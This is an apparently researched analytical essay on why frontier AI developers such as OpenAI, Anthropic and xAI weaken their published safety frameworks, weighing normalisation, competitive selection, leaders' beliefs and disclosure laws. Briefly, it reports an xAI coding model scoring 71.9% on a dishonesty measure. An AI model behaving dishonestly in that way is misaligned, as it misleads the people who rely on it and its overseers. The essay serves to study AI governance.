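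Managers can sincerely believe that each small departure from a standard is safe, so standards can slip without anyone weighing the trade-offs. The slippage should be gradual, because each uneventful release makes the next exception easier, and it should happen even at a developer with plenty of testers.

Gallagher describes a sequence at xAI that looks much like this. In August 2025, a week after setting its 50% limit on dishonesty, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. A later model scored 49%, just within the limit. xAI dropped the limit in June 2026.

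In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for hacking. Critics said OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not fully put in place. According to Gallagher, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. If nothing goes wrong, a disputed reading like this can become normal.

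The largest revisions do not look like drift. OpenAI weakened, removed or relocated 30 commitments in a single revision, and Holden Karnofsky spent a year pressing for the change to Anthropic's commitment to pause. OpenAI also had better grounds for confidence than a run of safe releases. It wrote in version 2 of its framework that its tests had shown its models could not yet pose severe risks, even without safeguards, and it expected to need stronger safeguards. However, practice could drift between versions even if the text changes all at once, and a comparison of frameworks would miss this.

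Normalisation also only partly explains Zhu's findings on changelogs. Changelogs will be incomplete if their writers know only about the changes they intended, but that would not explain why Zhu found weakened commitments harder to identify than strengthened ones. Decoupling would predict that difference.

Barkett and colleagues suggest that learning should produce revisions after new information about safety, while normalisation should produce them after competitive events, such as a rival's release. But ordinary competition would also produce revisions after competitive events. Counting releases without an incident would be more informative. If normalisation is at work, a commitment should be more likely to erode after ten such releases than after two, even if rivals have done nothing new.

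Evidence of this kind of drift may come too late to be useful because, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge, a full record exists only after the disaster. Their cases are *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Because all three ended badly, they can show how drift works but not how often it leads to disaster.

### Selection at the frontier

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that developers would discard their frameworks once these became inconvenient. As Gallagher summarises their argument, investors and suppliers of computing power will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns, so a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to maximise profit, whatever its founders wanted. Hermle and Leicht published their prediction well before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, so it deserves more credit than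 a forecast reported only afterwards. They did not predict which developers would loosen their frameworks most.

Taken further, the argument could explain why standards fall across the industry even if no company changes its character. Suppose ten developers are at the frontier, and five would drop a costly commitment while five would keep it. If the five that would keep it lose their funding, every remaining developer will be willing to drop it.

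The selection explanation predicts that a developer that keeps a burdensome commitment will fall behind its competitors. Under fit theory, such a developer can stay at the frontier if it has the staff, money and structure to support the commitment.

The record is consistent with selection but does not establish it. OpenAI and Anthropic have the highest weakening shares and make some of the strongest models, while none of the five developers that had left their frameworks unrevised makes models that strong. However, OpenAI and Anthropic were already among the leaders when they loosened their frameworks, and a developer whose models are far from any threshold has little reason to revise. Selection also requires that some developer kept a commitment and fell behind because of it, and there is no clear case of this among the twelve developers with frameworks.

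Anthropic's pause on general releases could become a test of the selection argument, which holds that only lax developers can survive at the frontier. If customers leave during the pause and investors then lose interest, the argument will look much stronger. If Anthropic stays at the frontier, the argument will be harder to maintain.

Selection may also operate on staff. When the people who care most about a commitment resign, as many of OpenAI's safety researchers did in 2024, those who remain may be more willing to accept a weaker one. The prevailing view within the company would then change even if nobody changed their mind.

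### Changes in leaders' beliefs

If leaders' beliefs drive revisions, a company's safety commitments should become stronger or weaker when a leader with different views takes over or an existing leader changes their mind. Fit theory predicts no change at those times unless the company's strategy, structure or resources also change.

Anthropic's commitment to pause seems to fit this explanation, because Karnofsky joined the company after it made the commitment. But Anthropic published its first major revision in October 2024, before he arrived, and that revision weakened, removed or relocated 47 of the 57 existing commitments it changed. The figure for version 3.0 was 56 of 60. Karnofsky may have had more influence over which commitments Anthropic dropped than over how many.

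The slowdown of November 2026 is better evidence that beliefs matter, although Anthropic's slack had also just increased. Amodei writes that his basic theory has not changed, and that AI is now surpassing people in one field after another. If new facts about AI convinced him that developers had to slow down, his change of belief is also a case of learning.

To test this explanation, researchers would need to record leaders' published views before a revision, just as they would need to publish misfit scores beforehand. Senior people join and leave these companies so often that almost any revision will follow some personnel change.

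### How the law changes the cost of revising

A California requirement to justify any material revision within thirty days took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and to state in the changelog for each update how and why the framework changed.

These duties make a revision slightly harder, because someone has to defend it in writing. They may deter changes that a developer would be embarrassed to explain. But as Zhu points out, neither set of rules requires a list of every commitment that changed, so a developer can comply with a general account and leave readers to find the details. Zhu proposes that the law require such a list, with the direction of each change.

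A legal minimum can also give a developer a reason to lower its own standard. Microsoft cited regulation when it extended the maximum time between discussions of its framework to twelve months, the same interval as in the EU code. If Microsoft was referring to that code, the code made a weaker commitment easier to justify.

Developers can respond to a law by putting less into the document it covers. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the Californian Act took effect. Gallagher calls it "significantly thinner" than the Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. OpenAI's separate document for regulators likewise applies only the "relevant parts" of its Preparedness Framework. Outsiders may also struggle to follow changes in these documents. Zhu found that Anthropic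 had withdrawn the three earlier versions of its compliance framework, so outsiders could not check its changelog against them.

So far there is no sign that the duties have made developers' accounts of their revisions clearer. Those accounts failed to fully identify 60% of material changes before 1 January 2026 and 67% after it. The weakening share fell from 78% to 72%, but the fall depends on which companies revised in each period. OpenAI, which has the highest share, revised only before that date, while Meta, Microsoft and Naver revised only after it. For the three developers that revised in both periods (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI), the combined share rose from 74% to 78%.

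The six traced revisions before the date had weakening shares of 25% to 100%, and the six after it had shares of 38% to 93%. With so few revisions and so much variation, the average would have to change by about 30 percentage points before a standard test could distinguish the change from chance. Even a change that large might have another cause, because models, rivals and company finances were changing at the same time.

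Compliance is easier to check than the law's effect on the average. Zhu found no account of xAI's revision of 30 June 2026, although the Californian duty had been in force for six months. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, and the lack of an account does not establish that it did, because the law does not define "material modification".

### Whether misfit is another name for competition

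The misfit score partly measures competition. One of its strategy items covers whether a delay would let a rival take customers. Two others cover revenue from new models and the need for money, which largely determine how much losing those customers would hurt the developer. A high score could therefore predict erosion of safety commitments even if structure and resourcing made no difference.

Researchers can avoid this by leaving out the strategy items. For Anthropic's commitment to pause, with the lower value for the unclear structure item, the score would then be:

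M = √((0.75² + 2²) / 2) = 1.51

This matches the full score to two decimal places. But Anthropic's inadequate security was a reason to drop the commitment mainly because rivals were close behind. Without close rivals, Anthropic could have paused for years while it built the protection it needed. Competition and misfit may therefore both be necessary for a developer to drop a commitment.

Suppose researchers sorted commitments by the strength of competition and by whether the developer has enough staff, time and authority to keep them. The invented figures below give the share of commitments that would erode in each group.

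| Situation | If only competition matters | If only misfit matters | If erosion needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak competition, low misfit | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Weak competition, high misfit | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Strong competition, low misfit | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Strong competition, high misfit | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Hiring testers or giving someone the power to stop a release could protect a commitment even in a race if erosion requires both competition and misfit, but will not if only competition matters. The most useful test would be to compare developers with low and high misfit under equally strong competition.

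OpenAI and Anthropic come closest to such a comparison. They compete for many of the same customers, but Anthropic has to consult an outside trust before it changes its policy, while OpenAI's leaders can revise theirs unless the board objects. The shares of their revisions that weakened commitments are still similar, at 94% and 88%. This slightly favours competition as the explanation, although the difference in structure may be too small to matter.

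Competition alone cannot explain Google DeepMind's revisions, because the share that weakened its commitments halved between September 2025 and April 2026 with no obvious easing of competition. Nobody measured the company's staffing, testing time or reporting lines before each revision, so we cannot tell whether misfit was the cause.

A joint pause, one of the forms of cooperation Felstead lists, would provide a cleaner test. Competing developers would agree to stop if a model crossed a safety threshold. If regulators allowed the agreement and all the leading developers joined, none would lose ground to the others by pausing. If one still failed to keep its commitment, that would be good evidence that misfit can cause erosion without competition, provided someone had recorded its shortage of staff or authority beforehand.
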